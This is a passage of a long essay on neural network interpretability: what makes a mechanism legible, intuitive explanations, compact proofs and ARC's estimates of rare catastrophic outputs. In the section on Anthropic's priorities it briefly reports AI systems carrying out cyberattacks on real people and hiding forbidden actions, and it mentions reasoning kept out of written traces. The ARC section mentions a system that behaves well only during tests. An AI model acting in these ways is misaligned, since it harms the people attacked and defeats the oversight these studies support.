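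The curve also has ripples. Neighbouring counts point in similar directions, as expected, and counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, but at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. An engineer who works with signals would recognise this as *ringing*, the oscillation that appears on both sides of a sharp peak when one builds the peak from too few waves. A reader unfamiliar with ringing might take it for a quirk of the model or a hidden link between distant counts.

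Gurnee and colleagues explain the ringing here by considering points on a ring, each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. This pattern is easy to achieve with one dimension for every point, but with fewer dimensions the best approximation keeps only the directions that carry most of the pattern. Those directions are the waves of the Fourier basis because the pattern looks the same from every point on the ring, which is also why waves simplify convolution. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore drops the waves that contribute least, which for a smooth peak are the highest-frequency ones.

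If each point in a ring of ten has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the others, the amounts of the waves with zero to five cycles are 2, 1.81, 1.31, 0.69, 0.19 and 0. Five dimensions can hold the flat wave and a cosine and a sine at each of one and two cycles. The last row of the table is the sum of only these waves, rescaled so that each point again has similarity 1 with itself.

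| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.70 | 0.12 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

The similarity falls below zero at three steps and is positive again at five, although the intended pattern contains no link between opposite points. The same ripples appeared when the researchers simulated 100 points in six dimensions that attract their near neighbours and repel the rest. Some readers of the modular addition work had asked for a prediction made in advance. Olah made one here, predicting ripples of this kind before another researcher, Liv Gorton, found them in an image model.

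The two descriptions differ most in how they treat the model's next step, in which an attention head (a single unit of an attention layer) compares the character count with the line width. In terms of curves, the head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so it responds strongly just before the line is full. In terms of features, the same operation is a list of interactions between every count feature and every width feature, and ten of each would give 100 pairs. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions true, but say that a reader who has only the features understands the mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, which they call a *complexity tax*.

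Thinking in curves also helped the researchers correctly predict, after finding one head that rotates the curve, that the model would need others to give the result enough curvature. The model does have several, which respond at different distances from the edge. One head alone gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, and the others help tell the two cases apart.

But the curve was much harder to find than the features. At first, the team didn't know to distinguish the line width from the character count, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. They doubt they could have found the mechanism without the features, which an automatic method had supplied. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the team tested them on text with known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic labels for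 such features often miss their role in counting. The list of features is more useful than the curve unless the reader already knows what the model is counting and can think in several dimensions.

The researchers tested their account by changing the activations. When they replaced the six-dimensional part with its average for a different count, the model's prediction of where to break the line changed. Deleting that part made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also devised a visual illusion for the model. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to two at-signs in a row, which mark a location in listings of code changes. Inserting two at-signs into the sentence about aluminum disrupted the line-break prediction, though most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Parts of the mechanism remain unexplained,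 including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

### One neuron for cats and cars

The counting researchers changed their vocabulary within one project. A similar change in how researchers describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, has taken years. The neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and it became the most famous example of a *polysemantic* neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely interfere. In that case, no single concept would cover both cats and cars, and a reader would have to separate the concepts before studying the neuron.

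Cammarata helped to establish this explanation and now rejects it. He argues that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. On his account, a reader who has only the names of objects to work with finds two jobs because they don't recognize the shared shape.

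His essay has similar examples from language models. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination may seem arbitrary to someone who sees only the finished neuron, but someone who has followed it through training can easily see the connection. Cammarata calls this kind of growth *recursive generalization*. In another case, an automatic tool reported that a neuron for the Titanic also had unrelated functions. Often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding words.

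Part of the difficulty in interpreting neurons came from the network itself. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If legibility is a relation between a mechanism and a reader, changing either one can improve it, and in this case much of the improvement came from changing the network.

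The essay has drawn sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the outlook for interpretability overall. Cammarata has since said that some people take his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

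These replies address how far the good news extends, but they don't settle whether the neuron detects a V. A patient reader can find something in common between almost any two things, so a shared trait proposed afterwards is weak evidence by itself. If the neuron does detect a V, a plain V with no animal or vehicle should activate it, and a cat photographed so that no V is visible should activate it much less. The description "cats and cars" doesn't make these predictions.

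### A puzzle with a known algorithm

In *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the trading firm Jane Street describes a puzzle in which it published every weight of a network and asked people to find out what the network did. The network output 0 for almost every input. Alex, a university student, heard about the puzzle from a roommate who had given up after two nights.

Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so someone must have built the network by hand. The last two layers were easy to read. They compare 16 numbers, each one byte in size, with 16 fixed targets. For a number v and a target x, they compute

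R(v − x − 1) − 2R(v − x) + R(v − x + 1)

where R replaces negative numbers with zero. This is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

The thousands of earlier layers were much harder. Alex spent hours looking for circuits he could follow, then gave the network to programs that solve large systems of constraints. He shrank the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging units that did the same thing. A different kind of solver reduced it to 20,000 variables after a day and then made no more progress.

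He then reasoned that if search programs could not work backwards from the output, the puzzle's designer had probably chosen a function that is hard to reverse. The best-known examples are *hash functions*, which turn a text into a short string of bytes that reveals almost nothing about it. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions work in blocks like that. He put some text into the network, computed several hashes of the same text with ordinary software, and compared them with the network's second-to-last layer. The match was MD5, a widely known hash function.

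The network's output differed from MD5's for inputs longer than 32 characters, so the match did not prove that it always computes MD5. Because he knew MD5, Alex could match the network's neurons to the variables in the standard algorithm and trace the difference to the first seven layers, which record the length of the input. A length of 384 bits should be stored in four bytes as 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Alex wrote to Jane Street about the bug and learned that it was an accident.

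Knowing how MD5 works did not give Alex the answer to the puzzle, because it doesn't allow anyone to reverse a hash. He had to try pairs of common English words until one produced the right hash, and his first list of 10,000 words was too short. The mechanism was therefore legible to him for finding a bug but not for finding the input. He also could not have predicted the hash of a new text without calculating it, and de Regt's criterion requires roughly that ability.

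The puzzle is also a favourable case for the view, because its designers wanted someone to solve it and started from a named, published algorithm. A trained network may contain no mechanism that anyone has named.

### Measuring legibility

The effort of learning a concept has to count as part of the effort of reading a mechanism. Otherwise, the view that legibility depends on the reader could fairly be called too obvious to be worth stating, since nobody understands anything without some concepts and some effort. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related worry about de Regt's account, that he puts so much into "context" that the word explains little. To see why learning has to count, suppose a network has memorised a random answer from 0 to 112 for each of the 12,769 pairs of inputs. Someone who already knows that table by heart and calls it "T" can describe the whole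 network in one letter. But they first had to learn the table, which contains about 87,000 bits of information, and fewer than one in 100,000 such tables has a description that is even 20 bits shorter. Knowing the table is useless for any other network, whereas people learn Fourier analysis once and can use it on many mechanisms.

Researchers can measure legibility if they specify a group of readers, a task and a limit on effort. A mechanism's legibility is the share of those readers who complete the task within the limit. For example, researchers could take two groups of equally able students, only one of which has studied Fourier analysis, and give both the weights of the network that adds modulo 23. They could then ask the students which two wrong answers the network scores highest for 17 + 9. If both groups did equally well, the claim that knowing Fourier analysis makes this network more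 legible would be false for that task. If the trained group did better, the researchers could teach the other group Fourier analysis and record how many hours it took to catch up. They could also teach a third group something equally difficult but irrelevant, to test whether Fourier analysis itself mattered or only the extra practice.

None of the three cases is an experiment of this kind. The counting team, Cammarata and Alex all gained new concepts while spending more time on the problem, so the two effects are hard to separate. Alex's case is the clearest, because he had worked for days without finding the answer before he thought of hash functions. But by then he had also learned a lot about the network's structure, including the repetition that led him to the answer.

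Another objection is that the view makes understanding arbitrary, so that anyone who feels they understand a network does. But whether someone can read a page of Finnish depends on what they know, not on how confident they feel. In 2002, the philosopher J. D. Trout warned that scientists have often been wrong when they felt they had understood something. De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, took this as an attack on the whole idea of understanding and replied by defending a pragmatic account. If understanding is an ability, Trout's warning is a reason to test people's understanding instead of asking them to rate it.

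A description can pass such a test without being faithful. De Regt accepts that idealised or even fictional models can provide understanding, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story might satisfy his conditions too. For a network, researchers can check the description separately by intervening on the mechanism, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped one count for another. Neither the result of that swap nor a mechanism's role in the network depends on anyone's vocabulary. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small model that learned to break lines and formed a similar counting curve. Deleting the directions that would later hold the curve had no effect early in training, but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

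### Mechanisms without a reader

The cases support the conclusion that the effort needed to understand a mechanism depends on what the reader knows, and that the right concept can greatly reduce that effort. They don't show that every mechanism would be easy for some reader. People write up the mechanisms they manage to understand, so a collection of successes is weak evidence about the rest. The random table is, in principle, hard for every reader, since understanding it requires absorbing about as much information as it contains. Networks that generalise must have found some regularity in their training data, but that regularity might still be too large for a person to hold in mind or depend on concepts that no human could learn.

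Humphreys defines opacity relative to an agent, X. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the elements that matter. Study can remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because nobody can examine and justify every step. People may still be able to interpret a network without doing so, because one short description can cover many steps, as "MD5" covered thousands of layers. But a given network may not have such a description, or people may not be able to use it.

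Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. Studies of modular addition and character counting support the principle in two tasks that people already knew how to do.

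## The view that explanations should be intuitive to people

One view is that interpretability should help people make decisions about AI systems. Doctors have to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis, engineers whether to correct a faulty system, and officials whether to stop a dangerous one. If an explanation is meant to help someone decide, even an exact one fails when that person can't use it.

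### Decisions that need an explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of someone who is refused a bank loan. Knowing the reasons can help them improve their next application, or contest the decision if it rests on a mistake. Lipton also describes a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients might get less of it. A doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" can see the danger at once, but would probably never find it in a complete list of a neural network's weights.

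Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that some systems, such as those that sort post or help aircraft avoid collisions, don't need explanations, because mistakes matter little or because long experience has shown that the system works. They argue that people need explanations when the designers could not specify everything they wanted. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might be dangerous, and fairness may be too abstract to write into a program. A medical system might be designed to lower patients' cholesterol without accounting for whether they will keep to the treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish such gaps from ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can calculate. Engineers can't calculate the effect of a requirement they left out, so someone has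 to examine the system's reasoning and judge it.

Anthropic's interpretability team now has to do this for its own models. Its main aim used to be a full account of how networks work, but over the past year it has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey sees a growing need to investigate such incidents, find their root causes and provide "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that goes against developers' intentions. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they reason. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude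 models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

These priorities support intuitive explanations for only part of the team's work. Lindsey also wants tools that monitor a model's activations for signs of misbehaviour, and such a tool can raise an alarm even if nobody finds its workings intuitive. But if a company tells the public why its model attacked someone, most people could not judge from an account in terms of directions and frequencies whether the company has fixed the problem.

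### Stepping through a model

Lipton's strictest standard for a transparent model is *simulatability*, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton argues that human abilities are limited enough that people's estimates would differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

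Even the small network that adds modulo 113 fails this test if the person has only its weights. The step from its 512 neurons to its scores takes 57,856 multiplications. A person who took ten seconds for each would need about 160 hours, or four working weeks, to check one sum.

Models with a reputation for simplicity can be unintuitive too. One example is a weighted sum of thousands of inputs. A *decision tree*, which reaches its prediction through a series of questions, can be large but still take little work to use. If each question has two answers, a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 end points, too many to keep in mind, but a person needs to answer only ten questions to get a prediction.

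Researchers now often use "simulatability" for something less demanding. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs from its explanations. This is closer to intuitiveness, and a mechanism can meet this standard but not Lipton's, or the reverse. A patient person could work out the MD5 hash of a short text with pencil and paper, because it takes only 64 steps of simple arithmetic, but could not predict the hash without doing those steps. Someone who knows the clock picture can predict near-ties in modular addition without stepping through the network.

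### What a new concept costs

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation *cognitive chunks*. A chunk may be a raw input, such as one pixel, or something an expert takes in as a whole, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, but the items can be large. A reader who recognizes the CIA, FBI and NSA in the letters CIAFBINSA has three items to remember instead of nine.

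An explanation can also define a new chunk and then use it, which often makes the explanation shorter. If a condition of five words appears in four rules, it takes up 20 words. Giving it a one-word name reduces this to ten, six for the definition and four for the uses, but the reader then has to learn the name.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much such changes slow people down. They invented a machine-learning system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Its explanations were short lists of rules, such as one that recommends dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of real systems. Every question was about a different alien, and participants could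 see the rules while they answered.

Each participant did three tasks. In simulation, they read some facts about the alien and chose a recommendation that would satisfy it. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation would satisfy the alien. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one of the facts would change whether the alien was satisfied with the recommendation.

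The researchers ran three experiments, each once with meals and once with medicines. One varied the length of the explanation, with 2, 5 or 10 rules and 2 or 5 terms in each rule's recommendation. Another varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether they were named or written out in full wherever they occurred. The last varied how often each condition appeared, from two to five times.

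Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't stop for more than five minutes on any question. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The table shows the estimated number of seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Meals |
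|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concepts | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, as did naming them. Length had a significant effect in only one setting, and repeating conditions had no significant effect in either. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because people took longer over explanations they found harder. Participants also rated explanations with more new concepts as harder to use.

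Designers of such rule lists have often tried to avoid repetition. These results suggest that repeated conditions slow readers only a little, and that replacing them with a name slows readers more. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. They suggest that a reader can work out an unnamed concept within one long line, but has to look up the definition of a named one on another line.

The experiment was close to a worst case for new vocabulary, though. Participants used each definition for only one question, so they could not spread the effort of learning it over many. A concept that takes ten seconds to learn and saves one second per use makes up for the learning time after ten uses, and researchers may use "frequency" thousands of times. Familiar names may also take less effort than new ones. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study by Schmid and others in which intermediate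 concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

People took 9 to 21 seconds longer on the counterfactual task than on simulation, depending on the experiment, and made more mistakes. Anyone who wants to correct a system has to ask counterfactual questions, because they need to know what would have changed the result. An explanation that lets people follow a decision may therefore still be too hard to use to correct it.

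### Grouping without naming

A more recent experiment supports part of this result. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught just under 100 people to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with an explanation of why they belonged to a category, then classified six new ones without help. Some participants got the full explanation. For others, the researchers grouped details that had the same effect, as in "water or mud", left out details that made no difference, or did both.

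People who had seen grouped details classified the new cases more accurately than people who had seen the full explanation. Those whose explanations had been both grouped and shortened also answered faster. Grouping alone did not slow people down significantly. The groupings had no names, so these results fit those of Lage and colleagues in suggesting that it may help to organise details into a unit without asking the reader to learn a new word for it. But Saribatur and colleagues did not test named groupings. Their groups of participants were also small and unequal, from 15 to 44 people, and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached statistical significance.

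Both experiments used short sets of rules that people can read directly. A researcher has to describe a neural network's mechanism before people can read it, and the concepts in that description may be much harder than "water or mud". The experiments are better evidence that new concepts make explanations harder to follow than of how much harder Fourier analysis would make them.

### Intuitive to whom

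One objection is that people differ in what they find intuitive, as the readers of the modular addition network did. If explanations must be intuitive to people in general, hardly any explanation of a network will qualify, but almost any might qualify if it only has to be intuitive to somebody.

Supporters can reply by specifying which people an explanation should be intuitive to. Doshi-Velez and Kim already say that the explanation a user needs depends partly on their expertise, because expertise affects how they group information. A clinician, for example, may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions. Experts may even prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller one that doesn't. The right explanation also depends on how much time the user has. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside needs one they can absorb quickly, whereas a scientist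 may have days.

The reply works, but it makes intuitiveness depend on the reader, just as legibility does. A company that has to explain an incident to its engineers, a regulator and the public may therefore need three versions, which could contradict one another unless they all derive from the same account of what happened. Researchers also have to choose the audience before they test the explanation, because otherwise they can always find someone, quite possibly a colleague, who understands it.

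### Clear but wrong

An explanation can also feel clear and be wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers, and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of each question. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.21 out of 5 on average. When they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only to 63.4%. In a study of this size, that difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

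The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the altered question. Others misled people with a plausible detail. One volunteer took a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive rather than diagnostic. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, and a model's account of its own reasoning is different from a researcher's description of its mechanism. Still, the result supports Trout's warning about the feeling of understanding. In the experiment with flowers and cacti, people's confidence was a slightly better guide to whether they were right. It was 80 out of 100 when they were right and 69 when they were wrong, but the groups with better explanations were not significantly more confident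 than the others.

Well-informed readers can be misled too, at least when they are AI systems. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes language models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. Other models then used the explanations to predict what would change that behaviour. This helped weak models but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently named specific changes and were often wrong. Researchers like to use models as readers because large studies with people are hard to do. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such models can bypass the explanation, and the model that Hong and Roth used as a reader agreed with their volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guesses on yes-or-no questions.

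The natural reply is to test an explanation's accuracy separately from how intuitive it is. Checking its predictions is not enough, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 is false but still predicts the right sum. Researchers can instead intervene on the mechanism, as in the character-counting study, or try to prove how closely the explanation matches the network.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, explains why the two tests should be kept apart. People tend to trust and understand models that match their expectations. If researchers score explanations by how people respond, explanations that match people's mistaken ideas of the model will score well. Researchers then publish and imitate the highest-scoring methods, which can build those mistakes into the field's tools. Lipton has a similar worry about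 explanations designed to satisfy people. College admissions officers have attributed decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was often discrimination, and an algorithm could learn to give equally plausible excuses.

Herman proposes two steps. Researchers first produce the most faithful description they can in some readable form, and test it without asking people whether they like it. Then they adapt it to its audience. For example, they might build a decision tree 40 questions deep, cut it to ten, and compare it with the full tree to see what was lost. If the shortened version of the pneumonia model left out the question about asthma, it would be easier to read, but readers could not use it to spot the danger.

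### An explanation for a decision

These replies narrow the supporters' position to the claim that an explanation is good enough for a decision if a named group of people can use it to do what the decision requires, and if it has passed a separate test of accuracy. This still rules out giving a regulator a description that only its authors can use. But it gives researchers little reason to prefer intuitive descriptions in their own work, because Herman's first step does not depend on who will read the result.

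It also doesn't guarantee that every faithful description can be adapted. If the people who must decide can't use any accurate version, they can learn more, rely on someone else's judgement or refuse to use the system for that purpose. Refusing has a drawback, though. Lipton warns that insisting on models doctors can follow may win their trust in the short term but hold back better health care.

Many decisions require understanding only a small part of a mechanism. An official deciding whether to shut down a model after a cyberattack may mainly want to know whether the model had recognised that its target was real. Researchers could answer in one sentence, even if finding the answer took months and a good deal of mathematics. The official would understand the sentence but would need another expert to check the evidence for it.

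## The view that explanations should be compact and exact

An expert checking the evidence for a one-sentence explanation needs something more exact than the sentence. Some researchers make exactness the main requirement. They consider an explanation good if it lets someone establish facts about a network with less work than running it on every input, whether or not anyone finds the explanation intuitive. For the network that adds modulo 113, this would save little work, because a computer can run every pair of inputs in moments. But nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so a fact about its behavior on all texts has to be established from its weights. The standard also excludes some explanations that merely sound right, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it adds by carrying the 1.

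### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these networks, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, from different random starting weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 (64⁴) possible sequences.

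The researchers first worked out the mechanism by the usual methods. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next lower integer, then raises each number's score in proportion to that attention. In the sequence 20, 23, 21, 22, the number 23 gets about 71% of the attention and 22 gets about 21%, so 23 ends up with the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This copying from attention to score is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

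A proof based on this mechanism has two parts. A program computes a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for every network of this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound on its accuracy.

Gross and colleagues score a proof on its length and tightness. Length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because a full written proof would have to include them all. Tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid proof without any computation, but the bound is worthless. Running the network on every sequence gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the mechanism, but takes about 140 trillion operations.

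Understanding the network makes it possible to check fewer cases. Take the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, where the network should answer 40. One of the numbers 5 and 9 pushes the network towards a wrong answer at least as strongly as the other, so replacing both with that number gives a sequence that is at least as hard. The researchers proved that if a network gets all such simplified sequences right, it must get the original right too, so they only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

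A still shorter proof checks each pair of largest number and last number, and assumes the worst case for the other numbers. This assumption often weakens the result only slightly, because the attention head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest.

Assuming the worst separately about different parts of a network can still make the bound needlessly low. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. If y = 1, the first part is 0 and the second is 10 or 11. If y = 2, the first is 10 and the second is 0 or 1. The sum is never below 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mostly on y can move its average for each y, 10.5 or 0.5, into the first part. The first part is then 10.5 for both values of y, and the rest of the second part is at least −0.5, so the bound becomes 10. In the proofs that go through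 pairs, this trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

The table shows averages over the 151 networks for four of the 102 proof strategies that the researchers tried.

| What the program goes through | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
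| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, with a cheap approximation of the attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second strategy needs about one four-millionth of the computation the first does, and its accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. After that, small reductions in computation lower accuracy a great deal. The last strategy saves hardly any computation in networks this small, but the amount it needs would grow more slowly as networks get larger.

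Faithfulness mattered as well as length. The proofs that need the least computation treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number. Networks that fit this description more closely tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same kind, although in the clearest case this accounted for only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other means, and researchers have since applied the test to networks that learn group operations.

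The experiment gives better evidence that understanding shortens proofs than that short proofs produce understanding. The researchers knew the mechanism before they wrote the proofs, and they report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. But the proofs did show where understanding was missing. The researchers could not shorten the copying step, and they did not know how the weights carry it out.

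### Why small errors loosen a proof

The head's attention scores come from multiplying four grids of weights. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from these grids, the remainder looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one changes its score by about 7, so the noise makes little difference to the answer.

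A proof has to show that the noise is small, but the researchers wanted to avoid the computation needed to multiply out all four grids. They could instead measure each grid separately and multiply the measurements. The leftover grids can stretch any list of numbers by at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4 times, which leads to a bound of 43. The measurement that takes the least computation, the square root of the sum of a grid's squared entries, leads to a bound of 2,732. The scores for all the numbers from 0 to 63 span only about 440, so if the error could be as large as 2,732, any number could get the most attention.

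Multiplying the measurements amounts to assuming that each grid passes on its largest errors in the direction that the next grid stretches most. In noise, these directions are unrelated, so most of the errors stay small. A simpler case is a sum of 100 errors, each either 1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 10, but someone who can't rule out that all the signs agree has to allow for 100. More layers make the problem worse, because every multiplication adds another worst-case assumption.

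A more sophisticated method lowered the bound to 5.67, but the version of it that needed the least computation gave 97. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

### Explanations for an algorithm to read

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, sets out a research programme for estimating the typical case. The centre, which helped to fund the work on compact proofs, wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Running the system on random inputs is a poor way to do this when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding a single case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸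 runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results.

The centre calls such reasoning *heuristic*. It treats quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so, unlike a proof, it can give a wrong estimate. An algorithm would use the explanation that supplies those reasons to compute the estimate, so the explanation could be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible to people.

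In the centre's loose sense, an estimate is *mechanistic* if it is derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are 1,048,576, and a rough calculation from its weights gives an average output of 0. It is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Estimating from this sample would give an average of 1. Without any further explanation, a mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because the results change the estimate only for the 100 inputs tested. This caution makes sense for a capable AI system, which might behave well only during tests, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

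The *matching sampling principle* is the centre's conjecture that such estimates need never do worse than sampling. Under this conjecture, every network design has an estimation method that works for any setting of the weights if it receives a suitable explanation. The explanation's length can be at most a fixed multiple of the size of the weights. The method must take about as long as running the network on N random inputs, and its squared error must be at most the variance of the output divided by N, which is the expected squared error of sampling. If the variance is 1 and N is 10,000, the estimate may typically be off by up to 0.01.

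As stated so far, the principle is trivial, because the explanation could contain the answer. The centre therefore splits the input into two parts and asks for the average output given a random value of one part. A short explanation can't list the answers for all possible values, so it has to describe something more general about the network. The principle is still not fully formal, because the centre has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

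### Estimates for random networks

The programme's main result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a network made only of MLP layers, with random weights, and estimate its average output over random inputs without running it on any of them.

A simple neuron's average output can be calculated exactly from its weights and the distribution of its inputs. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their weighted sum is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average from 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.29.

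Later layers are harder because their inputs depend on one another and no longer follow bell curves exactly. Wu and colleagues describe these inputs with *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones measure how much pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order, and takes the averages from the final layer. Including higher orders makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

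The researchers proved that for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, the method can be faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers neurons that apply polynomial functions, but the experiments used neurons like the one in the example. In networks 256 neurons wide, the method's error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

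The method helps most with rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. A random sample of that size would almost never contain such an event.

These methods are still weak on deep networks. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center opened a contest to improve them, predicting in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published entries with help from a language model and found that the leading ones relied on carefully spaced samples. One team built a mechanistic estimator with 77% less error than a version of the centre's method, but its error was still nearly eight times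 that of a good sampling method. The team did better by using calculations about the first nine layers to correct an estimate from samples.

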